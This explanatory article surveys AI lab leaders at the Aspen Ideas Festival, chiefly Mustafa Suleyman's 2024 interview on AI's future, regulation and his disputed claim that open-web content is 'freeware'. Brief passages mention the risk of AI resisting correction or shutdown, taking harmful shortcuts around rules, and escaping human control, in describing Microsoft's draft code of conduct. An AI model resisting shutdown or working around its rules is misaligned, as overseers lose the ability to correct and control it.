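# What AI lab leaders have said at the Aspen Ideas Festival

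## What is the Aspen Ideas Festival, and which AI lab leaders have spoken there?

The Aspen Ideas Festival is a public event of interviews, panels and talks that the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1949, holds each summer on its campus in Aspen, Colorado. The first festival took place in 2005, according to the Aspen Institute's *2023 Aspen Ideas Festival*. The speakers include politicians, judges, scientists, artists, writers and business executives. AI is one of many subjects. The 2024 programme also had sessions on Mexican drug cartels, women's rights in Iran and the return of wolves to Colorado, according to Aspen Journalism's *Masterminds mull in the mountains* (2024).

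In June 2024, Mustafa Suleyman and Sam Altman gave interviews at the Aspen Ideas Festival on consecutive days. Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, and Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both organisations are frontier AI labs, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are others. The text, images and other material that these models learn from are called training data. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but some speakers define it more strictly than others. Aspen Journalism's reporter took Suleyman to mean something much stricter, an AI that does every human task better than humans.

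### Who attends, and how the interviews get out

For 2026 the organisers split the festival into two halves and charged $5,200 for each, or $4,200 for people under 40 and $3,000 for students, according to the festival's registration page. A $15,000 patron pass covered both halves and a sister event on health. The comedian Bill Maher, who opened the 2024 festival, mocked his audience there for its lack of diversity. Aspen Public Radio's *Do locals matter?* (2026) covers residents' criticism of the choice of sessions and of how hard it is to get in.

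The Aspen Times' *Aspen Ideas Festival returns for its 20th year with thought-provoking discussions* reported beforehand that Altman's session was one of those open to people without a pass. He spoke in the Afternoon of Conversation, a block of headline interviews held in a music tent for an audience of more than 2,000, according to the festival's programme book (Aspen Ideas, 2025).

Most of the audience follows the festival from elsewhere. In its 2026 *Attendee Guide*, Aspen Ideas promised to post recordings of all sessions on the festival's website and YouTube within 48 hours. A weekly podcast, *Aspen Ideas to Go*, carries selected conversations through the rest of the year. The local station traditionally airs some sessions live or later the same day, and did so again in the year of the two interviews (Aspen Public Radio, 2024). Readers can therefore usually check press reports against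 a recording, which is worth doing because some of the reports are loose. The Aspen Journalism piece, for instance, calls Suleyman a "Pangloss" and mixes his answers with the reporter's speculation.

NBCUniversal News Group, the parent of NBC News and the business channel CNBC, began a multi-year partnership with the festival in 2022 (Aspen Institute, 2022). The partnership was still in place in 2024, when *Aspen Ideas Festival Announces Inspiring Leaders and Thinkers for 20th Year* (Aspen Institute, 2024) presented that year's event as a joint one and listed CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin among the featured moderators. The two journalists who questioned the lab heads, Sorkin and NBC's Lester Holt, therefore both worked for the festival's partner.

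That probably made little difference to how hard the questions were. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI was among the 2024 underwriters, the companies and foundations that help pay for the event. The underwriters did include Amazon and Meta, which compete with both companies in AI, and Comcast, which owns NBCUniversal. The format is a larger limit, because a chief executive interviewed before a paying audience is not under oath or confronted with documents, and can leave a question half answered without consequence.

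### The appearances since 2023

| Speaker | Role at the time | Date | Interviewer or moderator | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google; no longer an executive there | 26 June 2023 | Walter Isaacson | Regulation, war, elections and the future of AI |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer, Google DeepMind | June 2023, day unknown | Deirdre Bosa, CNBC | Safeguards against misuse (panel) |
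| James Manyika | Senior vice president, Google | Podcast of 9 November 2023; festival appearance unconfirmed | Thomas Friedman, *The New York Times* | Guardrails for AI |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Microsoft AI | Tuesday 25 June 2024 | Andrew Ross Sorkin, CNBC | The future of AI and its regulation |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Wednesday 26 June 2024 | Lester Holt, NBC | OpenAI and AI's effects (with Brian Chesky of Airbnb) |

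Only Suleyman and Altman were running frontier labs when they spoke. Schmidt had left Google's management, and the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Ideas Festival Announces Initial 2023 Speaker Lineup* identifies him first as co-founder of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture. He spoke with Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who co-wrote a book on AI with him. Isaacson, a biographer and former president of the Aspen Institute, moderated.

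NBC News Clone's *Aspen Ideas Festival* (2023) gives a detailed account of their session. The site reworks the text of NBC's live blog, so the gist is more reliable than the wording. Schmidt began with war, saying he had returned from a recent trip to Ukraine convinced that future fighting would involve swarms of drones. He predicted that every side in the 2024 US election would use generative AI to spread disinformation about its opponents, and said social media companies were not ready for it. He wanted Congress to narrow Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, because the platforms promote content that stirs up outrage, and he said free speech is a right of humans, not computers.

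Huttenlocher and Schmidt both worried about regulation, though in different ways. Huttenlocher thought the danger came more from people who misuse AI than from the technology, and that responsibility should rest with the companies that apply it to a particular use. He also warned that China would not restrain its own developers, so American rules could give it the lead. Schmidt thought the United States was a couple of years ahead.

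Schmidt, then 68, expected AGI within his lifetime, which is a loose forecast. He also made a more specific one, that AI would stay under fairly good human control for about ten years, or until about 2033, although systems might begin to show signs of making decisions independently. He and Huttenlocher had argued for three years over whether an AI could become sentient. Huttenlocher expected a fundamental difference between people and machines to remain because he did not believe that free will or spirituality would arise from a simulation.

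Ibrahim was the only serving frontier lab executive on the 2023 programme whose appearance is certain. She chairs Google DeepMind's internal work on responsibility, according to Aspen Ideas' speaker page *Lila Ibrahim*. Her fellow panellists were the social scientist Alondra Nelson and Christina Montgomery, head of privacy and trust at IBM. The panel discussed which guardrails could stop bad actors from causing the worst outcomes, and who has the power to set and enforce them. Aspen Ideas' summary lists those questions but none of Ibrahim's answers, so it is not evidence of Google DeepMind's position.

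In other AI sessions that year, Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, told the audience about a model for finding less toxic drugs. After a small change to its settings, it produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, including nerve agents, Menconi reported in *Ideas Fest speakers focus on blinding advance of AI in society*. Bratin Saha, then in charge of AI services at Amazon's cloud business, was hopeful about jobs. He said AI in Amazon's warehouses had let the company serve more customers, so it had needed more workers. When Bosa asked his audience who used a chatbot in everyday life, seven months after ChatGPT's release, about a third raised their hands.

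Manyika, the Google executive named in the podcast listings, is the company's senior vice president for research, technology and society. He has worked in AI since the 1990s and was at the time vice chair of President Biden's National AI Advisory Committee. In the episode, he and Friedman discuss how to leave room for innovation while preventing runaway harm. The web page for Aspen Ideas' *How Do We Put Guardrails on A.I.?* includes only one remark of his, a call for "a collective conversation between all of us, governments, and citizens". In it he treats setting the rules as a shared task, without specifying which rules or who would have the final say. The listing for Aspen Ideas to Go's *How Do We Put Guardrails on A.I.?* (2023) dates the 52-minute episode to 9 November 2023, more than four months after that year's festival closed. Neither page places the conversation at the festival.

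In his 2024 interview, titled "AI Super Thinker", Suleyman appeared alone and talked to Sorkin about where AI might be in five, ten or twenty years and whether governments should regulate it. The show notes from Aspen Ideas describe him as an advocate of the technology who does not mind some friction. Around that time, he called content on the open web "freeware". Altman appeared that year with his friend Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, in an interview titled "The Disruptors". Aspen Ideas' *Afternoon of Conversation* lists their talk as the first of three parts, before a discussion of American politics and an interview with the actress Jane Fonda.

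Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, may have been a third speaker from Microsoft or OpenAI that year. In April 2024 the Institute announced that he would talk with the festival's guest curator, Tina Brown, about leading a company in the age of AI. Programmes can change between April and June, so the announcement does not confirm that he spoke.

### 2025 and 2026

No head of a frontier lab is known to have spoken in 2025. Aspen Ideas' *Festival Speakers* listed nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Microsoft AI as of April that year. The organisers were still adding names, so probably no lab head spoke, but one may have been added later. The listed speakers with the closest ties to AI were a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, which is separate from Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, and the chief executive of Pano AI, a company that detects wildfires. The list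 also included the executive director of Aspen Digital, the Institute's technology programme.

The Afternoon of Conversation reflected the change of emphasis. Altman and Chesky had spoken there a year earlier, but this time the speakers were the artist Jeff Koons, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and a group of journalists on world affairs. The festival did display a computer mouse that Steve Jobs had put into a time capsule at a 1983 design conference in Aspen, where he predicted that people would one day have email in the palm of their hand.

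It is unclear whether the head of a frontier AI lab spoke at the 2026 festival, because the attendee guide came out before the organisers had announced any speakers. The festival ran from 25 June to 1 July and took its theme from the 250th anniversary of American independence, with "Inventing Tomorrow" as one of seven programme tracks. Two sessions on AI are confirmed, and neither involved a lab. On 26 June Jenn White of the public radio programme *1A* moderated a discussion of what happens to attention, memory and human connection as people hand more of their thinking to machines. Mount Sinai's *Ideas and Innovation* lists the speakers as Fanny Elahi, a neurologist at that hospital group, and the journalists Manoush Zomorodi and Joanna Stern. In the other session, Larry Fink, who heads the investment company BlackRock, told the journalist Fareed Zakaria he was excited about what AI was adding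 to the US economy. Aspen Public Radio's photo caption dates that talk "Tuesday, July 30", which must be a slip for 30 June, the Tuesday of the festival.

Suleyman and Altman are the first two lab leaders known to have spoken at the festival, but others may also have spoken there before 2023. AI was on the programme by 2017, when the festival held a session on "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Aspen Public Radio offered a recording of it in *Aspen Ideas Festival* (2017).

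### Events often confused with the festival

People from AI companies also speak at other events with "Aspen" in their name or address. The one most likely to be confused with the festival is the Aspen Security Forum, a conference on national security and foreign policy. The Aspen Strategy Group has presented it every year since 2010, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Tune in for Special Broadcasts from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum* (2026). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, spoke there on 20 July 2023 alongside the cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, according to the transcript in Aspen Security Forum's *Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, and Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's government business shared a panel there on 17 July 2025, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025).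 A quotation dated July probably comes from the forum, since the festival is held in late June and ends by about 1 July.

Fortune Brainstorm Tech is a conference that the business magazine Fortune runs for technology executives and investors. People can easily confuse it with the festival because both use the Aspen Meadows grounds and both took place in June in 2026, with Brainstorm Tech on 8–10 June. Fortune (2026) announced Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as a featured speaker.

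The Aspen Institute also holds events outside Colorado. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an interview at one in New York on 18 June 2026, a week before that year's festival opened.

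## What did Mustafa Suleyman say about AI's future, its risks and its regulation?

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He and the researcher Michael Bhaskar later wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book on the dangers of AI and how to prevent them. Suleyman has run Microsoft AI since March 2024, and he still held the post when he spoke at a Fortune conference in San Francisco on 7 December 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026).

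Suleyman dropped out of Oxford and worked as a negotiator for the United Nations and the Dutch government before starting DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, as Daniel recounts in *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool* (2024). Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and soon helped launch Inflection AI, a chatbot company, with Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board. Microsoft then hired him and much of Inflection's staff. He had been in that job for about three months when he spoke with Andrew Ross Sorkin in Aspen.

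The podcast version of their conversation, Aspen Ideas' *AI Superthinker* (2024), runs for 47 minutes. A TechCrunch article, which the blog Kowatek reposted as *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says he loves Sam Altman*, has the fullest set of direct quotations. Economy Solutions' *CEO of Microsoft AI speaks about the future of artificial intelligence* (2024) covers more subjects, including AGI and agents, but it is an unsigned list of key points from NBC's video that summarizes his answers rather than quoting them.

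### How far AI had come, and what he expected next

Suleyman compared AI in 2024 to the start of a baseball game, according to Economy Solutions. He thought developers had made significant progress but that much more would come in the next decade. He expected language models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, to organise more of people's daily lives. He thought an AI able to do any task a human can was possible in theory but not imminent.

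His later forecasts are bolder and easier to check. In December 2025 a Bloomberg (2025) interviewer asked him whether an autonomous agent could be buying her Christmas presents a year later. He said this was highly likely, and that agents would work within 18 months at worst. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that within a year or 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks done at a computer, including those in accounting, law, marketing and project management. In December he told the Fortune audience that models would outperform humans on "many, if not most" digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028.

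Lichtenberg calls the December version slightly roomier than the February one. It is also a weaker claim, because a model can beat people at a task that companies still give to people for reasons of trust, law or habit. Neither forecast covers physical work, so neither contradicts what Suleyman said at Aspen about an AI that can do everything. But they suggest that he now expects AI to reach much of that goal within about four and a half years of the interview.

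He bases this on the growth of AI since 2020, which he puts at a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. He calls the decade before that "the flat part of the exponential", when repeated tenfold gains had little effect on the world. He thinks training runs with 1,000 times today's computation are already on the way. His argument depends on more computation continuing to produce more ability, which has held so far but is an observed trend that might not continue.

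### Risk, friction and regulation

The risks Economy Solutions lists are mostly social. Suleyman wanted AI kept out of election campaigning because it could lead to misinformation and because he thought democracy should remain a human activity. He favoured aggressive action against people who spread disinformation, within the limits of free speech, and took some comfort from how well humans adapt. He also thought the world needed a new mechanism for governing AI globally. He considered energy use a significant problem, though he pointed to Microsoft's commitment to renewable power.

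Suleyman was less worried about schools. When Sorkin asked about children using AI for their work, Suleyman recalled the fear that calculators would make people worse at arithmetic, and said people should be careful about fearing the downside of every tool. He imagined a teacher holding a live conversation with an AI in front of the class.

Sorkin also raised a letter from that month in which former OpenAI employees said that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not taking safety seriously enough. Suleyman called the argument healthy. He said that, as "a Brit with European tendencies", he did not fear regulation the way others in the industry seemed to. "Friction is going to be our friend here," he said, because the technology was becoming so powerful, intimate and ever-present that it was fine to take stock. If the debate slowed AI development by six to 18 months or longer, he said, that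 would be "time well spent".

This was milder than a call for a pause, because the delay would be a side effect of people arguing about AI, and TechCrunch quotes no particular rule that he wanted a government to pass. He did say that regulation had made cars safer and better. Cars are a fair example of rules improving a product without destroying the industry, but lawmakers wrote most car safety rules after decades of crashes had shown them what went wrong. If some AI failures are hard to reverse, as Suleyman's own book warns, governments would have to write rules with much less experience.

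Suleyman still supports regulation. In December 2025, he told Bloomberg that it had improved most technologies, a view he knows is controversial in Silicon Valley, Storyboard18 reported. According to Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*, he also called for independent audits and government involvement in that interview, and said Microsoft would withhold superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) until it had proof that the technology could be controlled.

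At Aspen, Suleyman emphasized disinformation and taking stock, but he has since changed how he talks about AI's dangers. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reported one such warning in September 2026. Two months later he was "really, really nervous" about AI that improves AI, which he called a dangerous capability, as Abhijith M B reported in *Really, really nervous* (2026). In December he said of safety, alignment and containment, "I think it's the only thing that matters."

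Microsoft's most concrete response is a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it published for consultation on 14 September 2026. Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Under the code, models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The last rule addresses the risk that an AI trained to finish tasks may take harmful shortcuts. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above capability and autonomy, and requires a model to fail a task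 rather than work around the rules.

A day earlier Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had also said that advanced AI must remain under human control, while calling for wider access to it, as Compton reported in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (2026). The position is therefore Microsoft's as well as Suleyman's. The code is still weaker than the regulation he welcomed at Aspen, because Microsoft wrote it, can change it and will decide whether its models comply. At publication the company had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to apply a revised version from 2027.

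Suleyman's concern with control also explains his disagreement with Anthropic over whether AI can suffer. He told the Fortune audience that suffering requires a biological pain network, so a model cannot suffer and has no claim to moral protection. He also said that a model that first asked how it felt about a situation would be much harder to control. But a model could resist shutdown without feeling anything, or have feelings and still obey, so whether it can suffer is a separate question from whether it can be controlled.

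### The race, OpenAI and Sam Altman

Sorkin used the image of a bicycle race to ask what Microsoft would do once its AI business no longer depended so heavily on OpenAI. Suleyman replied, "I don't buy the metaphor that there is a finish line," and said people had to stop describing everything as a "ferocious race". Moments later he said Microsoft was in "ferocious competition" with OpenAI. The two statements are compatible, since companies can compete for decades without anybody winning for good, but neither answered Sorkin's question.

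He applied the same thinking to China. He argued that if officials in Washington assumed a new Cold War was the only possibility, each side would arm itself in response to the other's fear and the prediction would come true. He wanted cooperation and respect, while acknowledging different values. He also said the United States should pay close attention to the technology China was building and spreading around the world.

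Suleyman stressed both Microsoft's close partnership with OpenAI and OpenAI's independence. Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion, partly as cloud computing credit, and could build OpenAI's models into its own products. But Suleyman said Microsoft neither controlled OpenAI nor had anyone on its board. TechCrunch pointed out that Microsoft had commercial reasons to stress both. Investors and customers liked the partnership, but regulators might have intervened if it looked like a takeover. The European Union had accepted only that April that the partnership was not a takeover.

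Microsoft answered Sorkin's question about a year and a half later. A revised agreement with OpenAI freed it to pursue superintelligence on its own, and in November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to do so. Although he had rejected the language of racing, his announcement followed similar moves by two rivals that year. Sam Altman had set OpenAI the same goal in January, and Meta had reorganised its AI division around it in June. Microsoft AI now offers its own models for reasoning, coding, images and speech.

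Suleyman maintains that Microsoft is holding back. In December 2026 he said it was "probably" two or three months behind the best models, deliberately, because being at the front costs so much. That is a small gap for a company claiming restraint. His reason could be financial as easily as ethical, and outsiders can't easily tell a lab that chooses to be slightly behind from one that cannot catch up. Abhijith M B describes Microsoft as racing to the frontier.

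Suleyman spoke most warmly about Altman. He said he loved him dearly and believed that Altman meant what he said about safety and regulation: "He is not cynical, he is sincere." Suleyman was in a good position to judge in some ways, since he had competed with OpenAI for years and, according to a report by Semafor that month, had been examining its code for Microsoft. But he was also vouching for his employer's most important partner, and a chief executive's sincerity does not settle the former employees' complaints about how companies behaved.

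In October 2025 he publicly criticised an OpenAI product decision, calling erotic chatbot features like those planned for ChatGPT "very dangerous" and saying Microsoft would not build them, as Rogelberg reported in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI* (2025). He still praised Altman that December, calling him "courageous" and possibly one of the great entrepreneurs of their generation, according to Ma's *Microsoft AI boss Suleyman opens up about his peers* (2025). This time the praise was for the speed at which OpenAI was building data centres.

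### New knowledge at almost zero marginal cost

Suleyman's most ambitious forecast at Aspen was that in 15 or 20 years, people would be producing new scientific and cultural knowledge at almost zero marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit once the means of production exist), and that this knowledge would be open and available to everybody. He called the change a true inflection point in the history of the species, and described humanity as a collective "intellectual production engine" that needed new engines to speed up discovery.

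A week later Axios' *New AI hype alert* called the claim a telltale sign of a technology bubble. It made three main objections. First, building AI systems costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and running them takes a lot of hardware and energy. Second, knowledge is more than information, because people acquire it through learning and experience, while a language model often cannot tell when it lacks the facts to answer. Third, originality comes from people. The article called discovery "a uniquely human endeavor" and said AI could not do field research, design new experiments or create great art.

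The third objection has held up worst. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. A person was involved, but discovery is no longer something only people do. The proof doesn't affect Axios's narrower point about experiments, because mathematics needs no fieldwork or laboratory.

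The proof also weakens the objection about knowledge and information, at least in mathematics. A computer can check each step, so it doesn't matter whether Claude "knows" the theorem as a person would. Few other subjects can be checked this way. In history or medicine, somebody still has to find out whether a new claim is true, and doing so is part of the work of producing knowledge.

Axios conflated the cost of building a model with the cost of producing one more result. If a model costs $1 billion to build and yields a million useful results, building it adds $1,000 to the average cost of each result but nothing to the cost of the next one. The marginal cost can therefore be near zero despite high upfront spending, but somebody still has to recover the billion, which is a good reason to doubt that the results will be free. Running costs, however, rise with every extra result.

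The costs can be large. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that one of its models had worked with a researcher to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use, not counting the researcher's time, though that may well be cheap for a flaw that experts had missed in two years of review.

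Suleyman said in December 2026 that language, code, mathematics, images, video and audio were already "almost zero marginal cost capabilities". This is plausible for a routine paragraph or a short program, but wrong for discoveries like the HAWK attack. His original forecast was for 2039 at the earliest, and the price of a given result will probably drop a long way by then. However, researchers may spend the savings on harder problems, in which case the newest knowledge would stay expensive.

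The promise that the knowledge will be open to everybody is the weakest part, because owners do not have to give away what is cheap to produce. According to Economy Solutions' summary of the same interview, Microsoft itself supports open-source models but keeps powerful ones proprietary. Axios gave the example of Wikipedia, which is free to read but has to ask for donations. It also noted that the upfront costs are high even when AI companies pay nothing for their training material. Suleyman had told Sorkin that much of this material was "freeware".

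## Was Suleyman right that open-web content is "freeware"?

Suleyman was wrong that open-web content is freeware, but he may prove partly right about AI training. Copyright still covers most pages on the open web, meaning those anyone can read without paying or logging in, and publishing a page does not give other people permission to copy it. US law allows some copying without permission under the fair use doctrine. Two judges have applied that doctrine to training AI models, though neither based that decision on the material being openly available.

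### The question and the answer

About 13 minutes and 40 seconds into the recording, Sorkin turned to training data. He mentioned reports that OpenAI had transcribed YouTube videos and trained its models on the text, and he asked who was supposed to get value from such material. He then asked whether, to put it bluntly, AI companies had "effectively stolen the world's IP" (intellectual property).

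HotHardware's *Microsoft AI Chief Says It’s OK To Scrape And Steal Content* has the fullest transcript of Suleyman's reply. He called this "a very fair argument", then said "the social contract" for content already on the open web had been "that it is fair use" since the 1990s. Anyone could copy it or make something new with it, he said, and it had been "freeware, if you like".

Suleyman treated as a separate case websites and publishers that had told crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages, to take their content only for search indexes. He called this "a gray area" and said he expected it to go through the courts. When Sorkin asked what he meant, Suleyman said that some people had taken this information too, adding "I don't know who hasn't", and that it was right for the matter to be litigated.

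Published versions of Suleyman's remarks agree on the central sentences but differ elsewhere. Stack Diary's *Mustafa Suleyman's statements about copyright and AI* leaves out the "freeware" sentence and quotes him as saying he doesn't know "who has and who hasn't" taken the restricted material. HotHardware's wording implies that nearly everyone had taken it, and heise's *Head of Microsoft AI considers content on the internet to be "freeware"* agrees with HotHardware. Some reports also made his position clearer than it was. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman describes content on the open web* (2024) says he answered the theft question "in the negative", although he began by calling it fair. Windows Central's *Ever put content on the web?* (2024) reported at one point that he thought companies could not train on the restricted material, but he said only that its status was unclear.

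Sorkin then said that an author can read 40 books, write another and owe the 40 authors nothing beyond the price of their books. But nobody had imagined a machine that could produce "a million books every 10 seconds", he said, and he asked what the economics of that should be. Suleyman answered with his forecast of knowledge at almost zero marginal cost, but did not say what the 40 authors should get.

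### A custom, a licence and a legal defence

Suleyman treated a custom of the web, a licence and fair use as the same thing. A custom is what people usually tolerate, a licence is permission from the owner, and fair use is a legal defence that a copier can raise even if the owner objects.

Since the 1990s, most websites have followed a loose custom of letting search engines copy their pages because search engines send readers back. AI training offers no such exchange, since a chatbot can answer a question without sending anyone to the pages its model learned from. Goodwin, who had covered the search industry since 2007, wrote in *Microsoft AI CEO* that he knew of no "social contract" like the one Suleyman described.

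Courts have occasionally treated a custom as permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued Google for showing stored copies of his web pages. A federal court in Nevada ruled for Google, partly because the writer knew of a standard tag that would have prevented this and chose not to use it, which the court treated as an implied licence.

This is probably the best precedent for Suleyman's view, but it depends on the owner knowing what silence will permit. Windows Central asked how websites could have refused AI training before it became common. OpenAI didn't publish the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, until August 2023, months after it released GPT-4. Before then, a publisher that wanted to stay out of OpenAI's training data had to guess which crawlers were collecting the data. Creative Commons' *how to keep the internet human* (2026) describes everything online as having become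 "fair game" in practice, but the fact that companies behaved this way doesn't show that anyone agreed to it.

Freeware is copyrighted software that its owner lets people use without charge, often on terms that forbid changing or selling it. Even real freeware therefore rarely comes with the freedom to copy and rework that Suleyman described.

An ordinary web page gives people less permission than freeware does. *Microsoft's AI boss thinks it's perfectly okay to steal content* (Hollister, 2024) pointed out that in the United States, copyright begins when someone creates a work, with no need to apply for it. Giving those rights up is so difficult that lawyers had to write special licences for people who want to. Wikipedia is one of the most generous large sites on the web, but its licence lets people reuse its text only if they release the result on the same terms, according to Eve (2024),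 a professor of literature and publishing at Birkbeck, University of London. Most AI companies would not want to meet that condition.

Social media is a partial exception. *Microsoft’s Suleyman on AI Scraping*, a round-up of reactions, repeats the journalist Thomas Claburn's point that many people have compromised their rights by posting there. Users usually grant the platform a broad licence when they accept its terms, but they do not grant one to every company with a crawler.

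Whether copying is fair use depends on how the content is used, so a web page can't be fair use in itself. Complete Music Update's *Online content is ‘freeware’ and anyone can copy anything* (2024) made this objection a week after the interview. It might be fair for a critic to quote an article but unfair for a rival newspaper to reprint it. Under Section 107 of the US Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors, and no single factor is decisive. The table applies them to a news article that an AI company copies for training.

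| Factor | For the AI company | For the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | The model learns patterns of language, which is a different purpose from informing readers | The company sells access to the model, and its chatbot may answer the questions that the article answers |
| Nature of the work | The article is factual and already public | The reporter's wording and choice of detail are still creative |
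| Amount copied | Training may require the full text, and users may never see it | The company copies the whole article |
| Effect on the market | A model trained last year cannot replace today's paper | Readers may stop visiting the site, and the newspaper may lose licence fees |

The lack of a paywall matters very little here. It shows that the newspaper has published the article, which helps the company slightly on the second factor. But a free article can still earn advertising money, so the newspaper can lose its market even if it never charged readers.

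### What robots.txt does

The "gray area" in Suleyman's answer mostly concerns robots.txt, a text file where a website's owner lists which crawlers should stay away and which pages they should avoid. Operators can program their crawlers to obey the file, but it can't block crawlers that ignore it. Hollister argued that robots.txt was the real social contract of the 1990s, but noted that it was "not a legal document" and that OpenAI was reportedly among the companies ignoring it.

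Robots.txt has some legal force, but not much. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the copyright suits against OpenAI in New York, rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that ignoring robots.txt amounted to breaking a digital lock. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A publisher can still use the file as evidence that it never gave the kind of implied permission that helped Google in 2006. Such evidence would not defeat a fair use defence, because fair use needs no permission.

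Suleyman's rule, under which content is free to use unless the owner objects, is closer to European law than to American law. Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows people to copy accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. How far Article 4 covers generative AI is still in dispute.

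### The reaction

The X account Tsarathustra posted a clip of the answer on 25 June, the day of the interview. Windows Central, The Verge and SiliconANGLE covered the answer on Friday 28 June. The interview drew little notice until the clip began to trend that weekend, according to htxt, a South African technology site.

Most reactions were hostile. Hollister, a senior editor at The Verge, wrote that he had not expected a Microsoft executive to be "so very publicly and obviously wrong". OSNews rejected every part of the statement. HotHardware, which prohibits others from using its articles, compared the remark to an episode in 2016. That year, DeepMind obtained millions of patient records from British hospitals, largely without the patients' consent, and Suleyman dismissed the critics as people with a view to peddle. In *Microsoft’s AI boss causes a stir with his ‘fair use’ views*, Dredge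 (2024) expected music rightsholders to object as well. Record companies were already suing the AI music services Suno and Udio.

Many of these critics make their living from publishing on the web, so they had a direct interest in the answer. But there were also ties between the two sides. The Verge's parent company had a content deal with OpenAI, as Hollister disclosed, and Complete Music Update pointed out that Suleyman himself sat on the board of The Economist Group, a news publisher.

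Nobody prominent is known to have defended the remark as Suleyman made it. Eve came closest to defending the legal conclusion. He thought the remark showed a "deeply problematic understanding of copyright", but he also thought US courts might find AI training fair because they favour "transformative" uses, meaning those with a very different purpose from the original.

Eve was more worried about how authors would respond. He predicted they would turn against open licences, leaving the public with fewer good works to read for free and AI developers with worse material to train on. By February 2026 Creative Commons was describing a similar retreat, with lawsuits, more paywalls, commercial licensing deals and new technology for controlling access. Suleyman's remark gave critics a convenient summary of the attitude they objected to, but it didn't cause the retreat.

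The remark also drew attention because Microsoft was already being sued. *The New York Times* had sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. It alleged that OpenAI's training data drew on an archive of web pages with 16 million records from its sites, and that ChatGPT and Bing sometimes gave users access to paywalled articles, SiliconANGLE reported. Eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital filed a similar suit in April 2024, and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation, sued both companies in the week of the interview. Suleyman had good reason not to concede that training was unlawful, but he did not have to say that anyone could copy anything.

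### How Suleyman explained it, and what Microsoft pays for

Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, read the quotation back to Suleyman in a podcast interview published on 9 December 2024, *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web*. Suleyman replied that he had been describing how the world had perceived things up to that point. This recast his claim as one about past opinion, which is easier to defend than "anyone can copy it". He then made a new argument, that people can read the web to learn under fair use and "so can an AI".

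Building a training set differs from reading a page because it involves making copies. Copyright gives owners control over copying but not over reading, so a person doesn't need fair use to read a page. When Patel objected that publicly available material can still be under copyright, Suleyman agreed. He also said it was a grey area whether an AI could have the same fair use rights as a human.

Patel countered that nobody had agreed to the web's social contract and that Google had won it by repeatedly going to court over search, images and books. He doubted that AI companies could count on the same goodwill. Suleyman answered that AI would be more useful than search and that this would "weigh into the cases".

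According to The Verge's transcript, Suleyman said that Microsoft paid publishers directly for some paywalled content on MSN and in Copilot Daily, a news feature of its chatbot. He also said, "We already pay for books on a huge scale." These remarks are in tension with his statement minutes earlier that all of the training material for Microsoft's models had come from scraping publicly available sources. He also did not always distinguish between paying to show news in a product and paying to train on it.

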